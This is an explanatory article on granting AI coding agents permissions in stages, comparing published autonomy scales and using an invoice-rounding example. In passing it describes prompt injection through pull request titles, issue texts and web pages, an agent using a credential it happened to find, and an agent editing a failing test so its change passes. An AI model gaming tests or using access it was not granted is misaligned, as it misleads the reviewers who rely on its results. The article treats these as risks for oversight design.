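# Staged autonomy for AI coding agents: from advice to narrow production tasks

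## Coding agents, and why their permissions are granted in stages

A coding agent is an AI model with tools that let it read files, edit code and run commands to complete a task. Under staged autonomy, an organisation gradually expands what the agent may do without a person's involvement. The agent first gives advice, then works in a separate branch of the code, then runs automatically within fixed rules, and finally carries out a few narrow tasks that affect live systems. Each stage adds permissions, which are the actions the organisation authorises. These differ from the agent's capabilities, or what it is technically able to do, so an agent may well be able to delete a customer database before it has permission to change one.

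JetBrains, which sells coding agents, surveyed more than 15,000 developers worldwide for *AI Coding Agents* (2026) and found that 90% used a coding agent at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% daily. Agents can also do much of a job on their own. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) reports that they have begun proposing finished code changes in the background, and that related products build and launch complete applications.

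### How a change reaches users

Suppose a company's invoices sometimes come out a cent short because its program rounds the tax on each line before adding, when it should round only the total. For three items at $1.12 each, taxed at 20%, the tax on each item is 22.4 cents, which rounds to 22, so the invoice charges 66 cents in tax. The tax on the whole $3.36 is 67.2 cents, which rounds to 67. The company asks a coding agent to fix the code. Later it will give the agent the harder task of correcting the invoices already stored in its database.

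The code lives in a repository, which stores every file and the history of every change. To change something, a programmer opens a branch, a separate line of changes, and saves work there in steps called commits. Changes on the branch don't affect the main version until someone merges them into it. Before that, the programmer usually opens a pull request, a proposal to merge that shows the differences line by line so that colleagues can comment. Automated tests also run on the proposed changes. A test is a small program that runs the code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. Here, the input is three items at $1.12 and the right answer is a tax of 67 cents.

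Merging changes the main version of the code but does not by itself change what customers see. Deployment does, by installing the new version on the machines that serve customers. Those machines and the data behind them are called production. At many companies, a merge automatically triggers deployment, so anyone with permission to merge can in effect release code to customers.

Credentials (passwords, keys, access tokens) determine which systems a person or program can access. A database accepts a command from any program that presents the right credential, whether a careful accountant started it or an agent found the credential in a configuration file.

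Anthropic's *The AI-Native SDLC playbook*, from August 2026, divides the software development lifecycle (SDLC) into six phases: planning, design, building, testing, deployment and maintenance. (Anthropic makes the coding agent Claude Code.) Traditionally a different role owns each phase, so someone new sees the work at every handover. An agent that reads the request, writes the code and tests it removes several of those handovers.

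### The agent loop

Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that the word "agent" has no agreed definition. They quote OpenAI's definition, systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic's, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic's is more useful here because it describes how an agent works. In Anthropic's *Agent loop*, the model evaluates the request, calls tools, receives the results, and repeats until the task is complete. Bolin (2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

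An agent working on the invoice problem might start by searching the repository for the code that computes tax, then read that file and its tests. It plans to move the rounding out of the per-line calculation. It edits the file and runs the tests. One fails because years ago someone wrote the faulty 66 cents into it as the expected answer. The failure message goes back to the model as new input, and the loop repeats. This time the agent changes the expected value to 67, reruns the tests, sees them pass and hands the work back. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* sorts such steps into gathering context, taking action and verifying results, and adds that the three blend together.

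In this run the agent was right to change the test. But an agent that had misread the task could have made a wrong fix pass the same way, so passing tests are weaker evidence once the agent has edited them. In the simplest kind of loop that Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes, work stops when the model judges the task complete or needs more information, so stopping doesn't show that the result is correct. A person or process outside the loop still has to check it.

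A coding agent's model only produces requests, such as "run this command", and a surrounding program carries them out. Between the request and the action, an organisation can therefore insert an approval gate, which stops work until a named person, rule or automated check allows it to continue. It can also withhold the credential that the action needs, so the request fails whatever the model produces.

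### Why one switch fits badly

Many discussions of coding agents treat autonomy as a single setting. Either the agent asks before it acts, or it goes ahead. tianpan.co's *The Coding Agent Autonomy Curve*, an essay on a personal blog, argues that this is a category error, because an agent's actions differ so much in what they can cost. The essay ranks them on seven rungs:

- reading files
- running tests in a sandbox (an environment that technically limits which files, networks and credentials a process can reach)
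- writing to a branch
- opening a pull request
- merging
- deploying to production
- changing a whole fleet of servers at once

Either setting would cause problems on the invoice job. If the agent must always ask, it stops for permission to open each of several dozen files, and a person who has clicked "yes" forty times will probably click it again even if the next request needs careful review. An agent that never has to ask can open the files without interruption, but it can also run a delete command against the table of invoices if it finds a credential.

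How much harm an agent's mistake can do depends on its blast radius and its reversibility. Blast radius is the most damage a single wrong action could do. Reversibility is whether, how quickly and how completely someone can undo the action. A bad edit on a branch does little damage because customers never see it, and a developer can discard it in seconds. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) classes a coding agent's commit as reversible, but not a control command to an industrial chemical process.

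Undoing a commit is enough only while the commit stays in the repository. If the company has deployed a faulty invoice fix, undoing the commit restores the old code but doesn't recall the wrong invoices already sent to customers. The risk of an edit depends on whether anyone can undo its effects, so a harmless edit can become harmful once it is deployed.

Reading, the lowest level of permission, also carries risks, although the essay treats it as free of side effects. A file may contain a password, and a stranger's comment may contain instructions that the model then follows. The essay itself describes attacks on three well-known agents that began with specially written pull request titles and issue texts. Ranking actions one at a time misses this kind of chain, so any decision about what an agent may read has to account for what it can do next.

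*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a graded permission policy in use on a platform where coding agents help scientists run computing workflows. Agents need no approval to read logs and documentation or to make edits inside the user's own workflow and data folders. Writes anywhere else in the user's home directory always require approval, because an unnoticed change there could alter the agent's own permission settings. Submitting a workflow also always requires approval, even when the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands. Outside those project folders, the operators' policy does not yet exempt any class of action that changes something from confirmation.

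An obvious objection to granting permissions in stages is that approvals slow the work. Anthropic argues in its playbook that many teams have kept their old approval gates, reviews and handovers, and that these stall the gains from agents. Anthropic sells agents, but its argument is fair where teams require approval for harmless actions. Staging removes those gates and keeps the ones for merges and access to live data. There is still a real dispute about the actions in between, branch edits and pull requests, where mistakes are easy to undo and reviewers' time is scarce.

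An organisation that never defines an agent's autonomy gets whatever the tool does by default, according to code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, guidance for US military software teams.

### The four stages

The code.mil guidance uses six levels, and other published scales use different numbers. Four stages are enough to mark where the risks change: when the agent begins to act, when it begins to act without a person starting or approving each run, and when its actions reach live systems.

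| Stage | What the agent may do | What it may not do | Who approves | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory use | Read code, answer questions, draft a change | Edit files or run commands that change anything | The developer, who applies each change personally | The developer's own commit; a note of the agent's part is optional |
| Isolated work | Edit files and run tests in a sandbox, commit to its own branch, open a pull request | Merge, deploy or hold production credentials | A person who reviews the pull request and merges it | The task, the commands and their results, the changes, the reviewer's name and decision |
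| Controlled automation | Start on a trigger such as a new bug report, complete named classes of task, merge where a written rule allows it | Change the rules, checks or permissions that bind it; take on other classes of task | The team, which approves the rule in advance; automated checks on each run; a person for exceptions | The trigger, the version of the rule, the result of each check, the merge |
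| Narrow production tasks | Read named live data, prepare a change, make one tightly limited change | Alter production in general or go beyond the approved change | A named person, before each change to live systems or data | Who asked, who approved, what ran, the values before and after, the way to undo it |

The last column grows with each row because a person sees less of the work as it happens. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for recording what coding agents do, follows the same logic. It makes recording optional while the agent only suggests code, but requires signed proof of origin and a replayable log before an agent may merge and deploy unattended.

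The fix to the rounding code can pass through any of the first three stages. To correct the stored invoices, an agent can write a program on a branch and test it on copied data in a sandbox, but the program eventually has to write to the real database. That step belongs to the fourth stage however well the earlier ones went, because some customers have already paid their invoices and the company may have reported the tax.

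A stage therefore applies to a class of task, so one agent can be at several stages at once in the same company. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) describes an imagined team that works this way. Its agent makes small updates to outside software packages with no human involvement, because the team judges its tests and vulnerability scanner sufficient. The agent also builds a new refund feature autonomously, but it must consult someone when the specification is ambiguous, and a person reviews the evidence at the end. Any change to the login code needs a plan approved by a person beforehand and review at each step. The team writes these decisions down and revises them as results come in. An agent is thus promoted or demoted by giving it more or fewer permissions for one class of task, without changing its permissions for others.

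### Earlier scales of automation

Engineers were grading automation long before coding agents existed. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how people and computers could share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles. Their report includes a scale from 1 to 10 on which the machine does more of the work at each level, as Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan explain in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. The scale measures how work is divided between person and machine, but not how much harm a mistake could do, so stages for coding agents also have to specify what the agent can access.

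Cummings and colleagues use the Patriot missile system to show how much one step on such a scale can matter. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must approve each launch, while in automatic mode the operator has about 15 seconds to veto the computer's decision. Crews typically left the system in automatic mode. In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft within days of each other, incidents that Cummings and colleagues attribute to problems in that mode. A chance to veto is a much weaker safeguard than a required approval when the person has too little time or information to use it.

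The best-known automation scale today comes from the car industry. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), first issued in 2014, runs from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full driving automation). The level applies to the feature engaged at a given moment, so one car can operate at different levels during a trip. Similarly, one coding agent can be at different stages for different tasks.

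SAE International also defines each level by the role the design expects the person to play, regardless of what the person actually does. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver. The "who approves" column likewise assigns responsibility, so a reviewer who merges the invoice fix without reading it has still approved it.

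## Capability, autonomy and permission: how the published scales differ

Many published scales for AI agents run from 0 or 1 up to 5, but their levels are not interchangeable. A 3 may describe how much the user takes part in the work, how much freedom a company has granted the agent, or who reviews the code. To compare the scales, readers first need to separate capability, autonomy and permission, which people conflate in everyday talk of "autonomous agents".

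### Two agents that separate the notions

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design choice by an agent's developers. It defines autonomy as how far the agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. Capability is how well the agent performs, which researchers usually measure with benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks).

Suppose the company with the faulty invoices buys one of the strongest coding agents available but configures it to ask before every edit and command. The agent is highly capable and could probably fix the rounding alone, but this setup gives it little autonomy. Feng and colleagues describe the opposite case, a highly autonomous agent with very little capability. Its only tool is a calculator, and it runs all day in the background of an application, working through large numbers of sums unsupervised. There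 is little reason to supervise it as long as nothing important depends on the sums.

Permission is distinct from both capability and autonomy. The company may authorise an agent to correct stored invoices but still require a person to approve each correction. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes rules that separate permission from autonomy, so an organisation can let an agent take part in an action while limiting how independently the action proceeds.

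Feng and colleagues also use the word "agency" to mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. In practice, an agent's tools set the limits of its agency. Giving an agent a database password usually extends both its agency and its permission, but an agent that finds a password nobody meant to give it gains agency without permission.

Lassiter and Bent note that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which measure what an agent could do alone but not what a particular team allows it to do. What users allow varies a lot, even for a single product. In an Anthropic study summarised in dig.watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent work for long periods instead of approving each step, but interrupted it more often during complex tasks.

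### Feng and colleagues: the user's role

To show that autonomy can change while capability stays the same, Feng and colleagues hold the model, the tools, the computer and the request fixed. The user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. Only the user's role changes:

- **Operator (L1).** The user plans the research and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms and summarises a report on request.
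- **Collaborator (L2).** The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. They divide the tasks between them, and the user can take over the agent's share at any point.
- **Consultant (L3).** The agent plans and does the work, and asks for the user's expertise and preferences. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
- **Approver (L4).** The agent turns to the user only when it gets stuck, needs a credential, or wants sign-off for a consequential action.
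- **Observer (L5).** The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

At L4, users need a way to specify in advance which actions require their approval. Feng and colleagues leave open how an agent can reliably recognise a consequential action that the user didn't specify. This gap is serious because an agent that fails to recognise such an action will take it without asking.

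The levels also leave out what the agent's actions can affect. Someone who approves a spelling correction has the same role, approver, as someone who approves deleting a customer table. Neighbouring levels can carry similar risks, as Feng and colleagues conclude when they compare an L5 agent that can generate revenue by itself with an L4 agent that can do so after one simple approval. The "user" on their scale can be another AI agent, so an agent that asks a second agent before every step counts as barely autonomous even if no person sees any of the work.

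"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" suggests using its levels in governance. An outside body, such as a government institute or a non-profit, would issue "autonomy certificates" setting the highest level at which an agent may run with a given model, set of tools and environment. If the developer added a tool that can alter a database, the certificate would need renewal.

To find an agent's level, evaluators would first run it on test tasks without help. If it met a chosen success threshold, it would rate L5. Otherwise, they would repeat the tasks with more and more user involvement until it passed. The resulting level doesn't show whether an agent needed help because it is weak or because its developers built it to wait for instructions.

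### ExxonMobil: one scale for ability and one for authority

In *Separating Capability from Permission* (July 2026), Haining Zheng and colleagues at ExxonMobil use one scale, C1 to C5, for what an agent can do and another, A1 to A5, for what the company allows it to do.

| Grade | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognises patterns or does simple reasoning; returns a result when called | Carries out one bounded task when a person calls it |
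| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide | Gives advice; people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plans, calls tools and completes tasks that people define | Carries out multi-step work under supervision; actions need approval, a way back or another safeguard |
| 4 | Plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits; nobody approves individual steps |
| 5 | Monitors its work, adapts, and can run an entire operation | Makes and carries out decisions within policies that people authorise beforehand |

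Reviewers grade capability first, and that grade caps the permission, so a C4 agent can get A4 at most. They then decide whether the risk is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, who is accountable, and what would limit the damage. If the risk is too high, they choose a lower permission grade. If it is still unacceptable at A1, where the procedure ends, the company has to redesign the application before using it. Reviewers judge what is acceptable using a risk questionnaire that ExxonMobil already had. Another organisation would have to supply its own standard, and doing so would be most of the difficulty in using the procedure.

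The company applied the procedure to a system that finds and repairs gaps in drilling-sensor data. A supervising agent passes each request to specialised agents that detect the gap, search the logs for its cause and start a "backfill" job to restore the missing data. Each specialised agent is rated only C3, but the reviewers rated the whole system C4 because the agents together can pursue the broader goal of finding and fixing gaps.

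ExxonMobil runs it at A3. An unsupervised backfill job could corrupt other data that depends on it or introduce unnoticed errors, so a person approves consequential actions and can step in or reverse them. The reviewers accepted A3, rather than advice only, because people can check the output against reliable data, each specialised agent reasons over only three or four steps, and the repairs are reversible. The last reason is weaker than it looks, because someone has to discover a silent error before anyone can reverse it.

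The other system advises oil-field engineers, who have about 20,000 unstructured field reports to review each year. It queries databases, reads engineering drawings and calculates equipment sizes, so it is rated C3. The company could have allowed A3 but chose A2, so the system only makes recommendations. There is no independent source of right answers to check it against, and interpreting the reports often takes an engineer's experience. No one can undo a wrong equipment size once the equipment is down the well, where a failure may endanger people.

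In both cases the deciding factors were whether people could check and undo the work. ExxonMobil could also move the data-repair system down to A2 and back up without reassessing its capability. The company chose both examples, though, and Zheng and colleagues leave evaluating the framework to future work.

At the bottom of the permission scale, a lower grade doesn't always mean less right to act. An A1 agent carries out a task, while an A2 agent only gives advice, yet A2 ranks higher, apparently because its mistakes can spread further. An A1 error stays within one call, and the person who made the call corrects it, whereas bad advice can distort a larger decision. The cap also leaves no place for the calculator agent that runs unwatched all day. It would presumably rate C1, which limits it to A1, where a person has to start every task.

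### The Department of War: permitted actions for each task

The code.mil guidance comes from the US Department of War, whose *Play: AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance* sets out what an agent may do on a specific task. "Synchronous" work happens while the developer is present, and "asynchronous" work while the developer is away.

| Level | Label | Mode | What the agent may do | The person's part |
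|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suggest | Synchronous | Give advice; no file edits or commands | Reads it and decides independently |
| 1 | Draft Artifacts | Synchronous | Draft text, code snippets, plans and checklists | Reviews the draft and applies changes by hand |
| 2 | Propose Changes | Either | Produce a proposed code change and a test plan | Reviews both, then applies or rejects the change |
| 3 | Bounded Execution | Either | Run commands in a constrained environment such as a sandbox, once the team has defined its scope and when to roll back | Monitors, reviews the output, can roll back |
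| 4 | Create PR/MR | Asynchronous | Open a pull request (also called a merge request) with supporting evidence, but not merge it | Reviews it and decides whether to merge |
| 5 | Autonomous Merge/Deploy | Asynchronous | Merge and deploy; DoW advises against this in most environments and requires formal governance and executive authorisation | Monitors and handles exceptions |

DoW recommends Levels 1 and 2 for broad adoption, with mandatory review before anyone applies a change. Teams whose data is more sensitive than Impact Level 2 on the department's own scale should start at Level 0 or 1. This baseline corresponds to advisory use in the four stages.

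Each task has its own level, so a developer may use Level 0 for sensitive restructuring and Level 2 for routine tests in the same session. DoW suggests Level 0 for exploring unfamiliar code, Level 1 or 2 for security analysis, Level 3 for automated test runs, and Level 4 for routine updates to outside software packages. It allows Level 4 at most for production deployment. A Level 4 agent can't merge, so it may propose a change that someone later deploys, but it can't deploy anything itself.

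A DoW working group is considering whether to restructure the scale to better suit asynchronous work and match industry frameworks. In the meantime, the department considers the current scale suitable for use.

DoW pairs the scale with a broader framework, *Play: Navigating the AI Autonomy Continuum*, which the same department published under its older name, the Department of Defense (DoD). The framework describes four patterns for using AI in software development: assistive tools, delegated agents, orchestrated systems of several agents, and adaptive systems that improve themselves. The pattern describes how a team has built its workflow, and the level sets what an agent may do on one task within it. DoW matches assistive tools to Levels 0–1, delegated agents to 1–4, orchestrated systems to 3–4 and adaptive systems to 4–5. These ranges are wide, so the pattern alone doesn't determine what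 an agent may do. For example, one delegated agent might only draft a checklist while another opens pull requests.

### Shapiro's ladder: who does the work

In January 2026 the technology entrepreneur Dan Shapiro proposed a scale for AI-assisted programming modelled on the levels of driving automation. *The Five Levels* (Willison, 2026) summarises the scale, which has six levels because the count starts at zero. At Level 0 the AI is a kind of autocomplete. At Level 1 it resembles an intern who writes unimportant snippets, and at Level 2 a junior developer whose partner still reviews every line. At Level 3 the AI writes most of the code and the person reviews it full-time. At Level 4 the person works on specifications and plans, like a manager, while agents do the rest.

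Level 5 is the "dark software factory", where nobody reads the code. Willison talked to a team at StrongDM that works this way. Its agents put much of their effort into testing, simulating related systems and running demonstrations to show that the software works.

This ladder describes how people and AI divide the work but doesn't set permissions. A programmer at Level 0 may have a production password on the same laptop as the autocomplete tool, while a company at Level 5 can still require a named person to approve every deployment.

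Phoenix argues in *The Five Levels Are Gated by Verification, Not Intelligence* that the level is a property of the repository rather than of the developer or the model, because a team's ability to verify the code limits it. If so, the same engineer with the same agent could reasonably work at Level 3 on a well-tested program and at Level 1 on an old one with hardly any tests.

### Where the scales fail to line up

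The four stages match these scales only approximately.

| Stage | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Allowed autonomy (ExxonMobil) | Permitted actions (DoW) | Division of work (Shapiro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory use | Operator | A2 | 0–2 | 0–1 |
| Isolated work | Collaborator to approver | A1 or A3 | 3–4 | 2–3 |
| Controlled automation | Approver, sometimes observer | A3–A4 | 3–5 | 4–5 |
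| Narrow production tasks | Approver | A3 | No matching level | No matching level |

DoW's Level 5 covers both merging and deploying, so the scale has no level for an agent that may merge but not deploy. That makes sense where a merge automatically triggers deployment. But suppose the invoice company deploys only on Fridays, after a manager has checked the week's changes. If an agent merges a corrected comment on Monday, customers notice nothing, and a developer has four days to undo it. Dash0's *The Six Levels of Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), from a software vendor, adds a "Level 3.5" for almost this case, in which routine changes merge automatically in services that qualify, while changes to areas such as billing still wait for a person.

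Correcting the stored invoices also falls in a gap, between DoW's Level 4 and Level 5. The agent would make one limited change to live data after a named person approves it. Level 4 doesn't allow this because it stops at the pull request, while Level 5 allows far more than the task needs, giving the agent general authority to merge and deploy.

ExxonMobil's A3 rating is broad enough to fit three of the four stages. *Separating Capability from Permission* uses it both for a coding agent that commits changes to a repository and for a system that repairs data on a live platform. An A3 rating means approval, reversibility or some other safeguard limits the harm, but a reviewer still has to ask which one.

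The four stages have a blind spot of their own. A program that scans the code for security problems every night and posts a report starts by itself, which makes it controlled automation, yet it can change less than an agent doing isolated work. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, call this kind of system an "autonomous monitor". They consider it viable even under strict compliance rules, since it can't alter any record. So a later stage doesn't always bring more permissions of every kind. (Some scales, such as the one in *Soei*, also set the evidence an agent needs for each level.)

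### Whether everyone should climb

A scale that runs from 0 to 5 makes 5 look like the goal, and some authors treat the levels as a path. Shapiro, excerpted in werd.io's *The Five Levels*, writes that dozens of companies have each "moved through five clear tiers of automation". Dash0 insists that no organisation can skip a level. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, warns of "autonomy as status", where teams take a higher level as proof of capability and give agents more freedom than the teams' checks support.

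Dash0 is right that a team can't safely merge changes automatically until it has working automated checks, and that the team learns which services are suitable for automatic merging by running those checks for a while. Later steps also depend on what the team has learned from earlier failures. But Dash0's sources are less independent and less unanimous than it claims. It says more than a dozen authors reached the same levels independently and all agree about the order, yet by its own account they all take the driving levels as their reference frame. Its list of sources also counts the framework by Feng and colleagues twice, once for each place of publication. Feng and colleagues don't recommend moving up the levels at all; they write that more autonomy doesn't simply make a better agent.

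DoD argues, under the heading "Why Patterns, Not Stages?", that risk depends on the work and not on how advanced the organisation is. For example, a very experienced team may limit AI to assistive tools for cryptographic code but let several agents coordinate its deployments. The driving levels don't support a required progression either. SAE International's *Automated Driving* calls them "descriptive rather than normative" and says they imply no particular order of market introduction.

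Organisations report practices closer to DoD's picture. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, respondents consistently described AI's authority as varying within a single organisation. One organisation runs autonomous agents to analyse and modernise old systems but leaves major architectural decisions to people. The study is evidence that varying AI's authority in this way is common, but it doesn't show that doing so is safe.

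The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. DoD advises against orchestrated systems for organisations that haven't yet succeeded with assistive tools and delegated agents, so it accepts that preparation has an order. Dash0 accepts that login code, billing and customer data may never qualify for automatic merging. Both positions are compatible with staged autonomy as long as stages are assigned to classes of task, so that a team can keep its login code at advisory use indefinitely without this counting as a failure to advance.

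### What a single number hides

The other common objection, which predates today's coding agents, is to defining levels of autonomy at all. The Defense Science Board advised the Pentagon to "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy" and develop a reference framework instead. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) dates the board's report to July 2012 and describes a framework with three facets, one of which concerns scope of control.

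A single number may merge properties that vary separately. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) use four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much an agent can affect its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. They profile each system on these dimensions, including a Waymo self-driving car and the game-playing program AlphaGo. For coding agents, Osmani argues that a single ladder confuses how much one agent is allowed to do with how well a person coordinates many agents at once.

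*An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues, 2026) splits autonomy into four kinds of authority: carrying out a task, breaking it into smaller tasks, starting new tasks, and changing how the collaboration works. An agent can have or lack each one, which gives 16 combinations. The paper's scale has five levels but covers only four of these combinations, because the two lowest levels both grant none of the four kinds of authority. Some of the missing combinations would make little sense, but others are ordinary. For example, an agent that may break the rounding fix into smaller tasks but may not start new ones fits no level, because the scale grants both rights together.

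Safin and Balta keep the five user roles as one scale and add a second for what the agent can reach. The second scale runs from a model that only reasons about the text it receives, through safe local tools and read-only access, to writes that are easy to undo, and then writes that are hard to undo. Reversibility belongs on this second scale because it depends on the action and not on who authorises it; a payment is just as hard to recover when a finance manager has approved it.

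Two of their examples show what a single number would leave out. A "supertool" can update official records, but only when a person orders each step. An autonomous monitor works unsupervised but can only read. It isn't clear which should get the higher number, because the supertool can do more damage but the monitor needs less human involvement.

Safin and Balta also disagree with Feng and colleagues that developers can treat the two dimensions independently. Safin and Balta argue that when people have less opportunity to catch mistakes, the agent's reach has to shrink to what it can handle reliably alone. That seems right as a rule for choosing a setting, even though developers can technically set the two separately. Safin and Balta sketch the trade-off as a set of curves, but they give no formula or measurements for working out how much reach to give up.

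The practical case for a short scale is that people will use it. Zheng and colleagues point out in *Separating Capability from Permission* that the lawyers and risk managers who also take part in these reviews may ignore a complicated framework or apply it inconsistently. Safin and Balta's two scales already give 25 combinations. A single stage name can work if the organisation also writes down the details the name leaves out.

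The invoice correction would be at the "narrow production tasks" stage. The details might be a credential that can change only the tax column, a fixed list of affected invoices, a finance manager who approves the new values before the agent writes them, and a saved copy of the old values. If someone replaces the narrow credential with one that has full access, the stage is still called "narrow production tasks", but a mistake could now affect the whole database instead of one column.

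## Advisory use: the agent suggests and a person acts

An agent is at the advisory stage if a person carries out every edit and command, regardless of the length or quality of the agent's advice. An agent that drafts a thousand lines of code for a developer to paste in is still advising. It is no longer at this stage if it edits a file itself, even to correct a comma.

Advice comes in three forms, which match Levels 0 to 2 on DoW's scale. If a developer asks why invoices come out a cent short, the agent might point out the rounding error. It might also draft a corrected function, which the developer copies into the file. Or it might propose a patch (a list of the exact lines to add and remove) and a test plan of which inputs to try and what results to expect. The developer then applies the patch and runs the tests. If the agent applies the patch itself after the developer clicks "yes", it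 is acting with approval, which is no longer advisory use.

kgao, in *Agentic Coding Is a Spectrum*, gives a reason to keep ambiguous, critical or creative work at this stage: writing the code is part of thinking the problem through.

### What the agent may read

An advisory agent needs tools for searching and opening files, but it needs no permission to write or to run commands. It doesn't need permission to run tests either, because a test can write to a database or call another service. A read-only credential enforces these limits more reliably than an instruction to the model.

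When a coding agent reads a file, it usually also sends the contents outside the company, because most agents use a model that runs on the provider's computers. Besides code, repositories often hold passwords in configuration files, the names of internal servers, and copies of customer records that developers use for testing. According to code.mil, teams should decide before adopting any AI workflow which categories of data they may share with AI systems and which they must redact or exclude.

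The same guidance warns that vague instructions such as "try not to include sensitive information" fail. It recommends precise ones, such as an instruction to replace anything that looks like an IP address before producing output. But the model has read the address by then, and if the model runs at an outside provider, the address has left the company. To keep a secret from the provider, the company has to remove it from the file or block access to the file before the agent opens it.

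Developers may not notice leaks of sensitive data. *Tab, Tab, Bug* (2026) surveyed developers about editors that predict their next edit, and 37.5% said they had never encountered such a leak in production work. Junior developers made up 60% of that group but only 36.4% of the whole sample, which the paper takes as a sign that inexperienced people miss leaks. That is plausible, though juniors may also work with less sensitive data.

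For the invoice fix, the agent needs the tax calculation code, its tests and the company's rounding rule. It doesn't need the table of real invoices, because a made-up invoice for three items at $1.12 reproduces the fault just as well.

Web search is compatible with advisory use, since the agent changes nothing, but it should require a separate permission. Each query sends text to an outside company, so an agent that copies an error message into a query may disclose the name of an internal server or a piece of confidential code. The pages it opens may also contain instructions aimed at the model, an attack known as prompt injection. An advisory agent can't edit files on an attacker's behalf, but it can recommend a malicious software package or put confidential text into its next query. A company might allow web search for an agent that reads only public code, and limit an agent that reads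 confidential code to an in-house copy of the documentation.

### Records and responsibility

Under the code.mil guidance, the person who reviews and approves AI-generated work is accountable for it. The developer who applies the invoice fix is therefore as accountable for it as if no agent had been involved. Under the same guidance, the authority to approve such work on government contracts should follow the programme's oversight structure rather than go to the nearest technical reviewer.

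Records can be light at this stage. code.mil requires no traceability when a developer only asks for architectural guidance, though it suggests noting AI's influence in the team's record of design decisions. It also recommends logging prompts. In an eye-tracking experiment reported in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026), 14 of 32 practitioners consulted the prompt while reviewing code, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. For a small fix, the developer can record the request, the tool and what they checked in one line of the commit message. Full prompt logs need the same protection as the code they quote.

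A developer who pastes the agent's suggested commands into a terminal without reading them is still using it as an advisor, because a person runs each command and is accountable for it. But the commands run with all of the developer's credentials, which may include access to production. Advisory use can therefore be riskier for this developer than isolated work, where an agent could run the same commands in a sandbox and do far less damage.

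*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) describes something close to it. In recordings of 24 programmers' sessions, some participants pasted in an AI fix, saw it fail, and then tried small variations without much logic. The bad attempts did no harm because they went to a program that checks whether code is correct, but a live database has no such protection. The simplest precaution is to keep production credentials out of the terminal where developers try out suggestions.

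### How well people catch bad advice

The case for advisory use, including ExxonMobil's decision to limit its oil-field system to recommendations, depends on the person rejecting bad advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews earlier research and describes two ways people can fail at this. They may follow wrong advice or miss a problem because the automated aid didn't flag it.

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested 44 professional developers on two security tasks. Each developer did one task with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and the other without AI. On the harder task, which involved access to a Gmail account, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot produced working code, compared with 10 of 22 without it. None of the solutions to either task was fully secure, although the developers had been told that their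 code would be assessed for security.

Few developers realised this. With Copilot, one of 22 on the easier task and two of 22 on the harder one said their solution was insecure. Without it, three and five said so, and the difference was not statistically significant. So the experiment doesn't show that Copilot made people careless. The more basic problem is that developers who don't know what a secure solution requires can't judge whether their code is secure, with or without AI. Copilot helped more participants finish, and working code is more likely to reach users.

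Copilot ran on GPT-4o, a model well behind today's, so its error rate is out of date. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) still found at least one vulnerability in more than 73% of the code snippets that seven tools wrote for security-related scenarios. The researchers built those scenarios around common types of vulnerability, so the figure doesn't apply to ordinary work such as the invoice fix.

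Surveys give a mixed picture of how carefully people check AI output. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% of 116 respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI code before running it, and 99.1% had at least once accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Most programmers have probably done the same with a colleague's code, so the second figure is less alarming than it sounds. *Exploring Dependence, Overreliance, and Addiction Related Behaviors Associated with Large Language Model* (2026) found that the software engineers in its sample generally verified AI output, although they increasingly turned to AI first for information.

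*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) tested a tool that drafts patches in response to reviewers' comments. In a randomised trial, reviews took longer when reviewers saw more of these patches, because they felt responsible for checking them. The delay disappeared when the team collapsed the patches in the reviewers' view and left the code's authors to deal with them. Checking suggestions properly therefore takes up some of the time they save.

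Telling people code came from an AI doesn't reliably make them check it better. Khojah and colleagues gave 32 practitioners code that people had written and labelled parts of it as AI-generated. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled parts, but their eye movements suggested they read them no more thoroughly. The researchers had planted faults in the code but didn't measure whether anyone found them.

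In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 125 people, mostly master's students, to choose between two AI-written patches. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one of the two. Most ignored this information, but some switched to the supposedly human-written patch, and a few admitted the bias.

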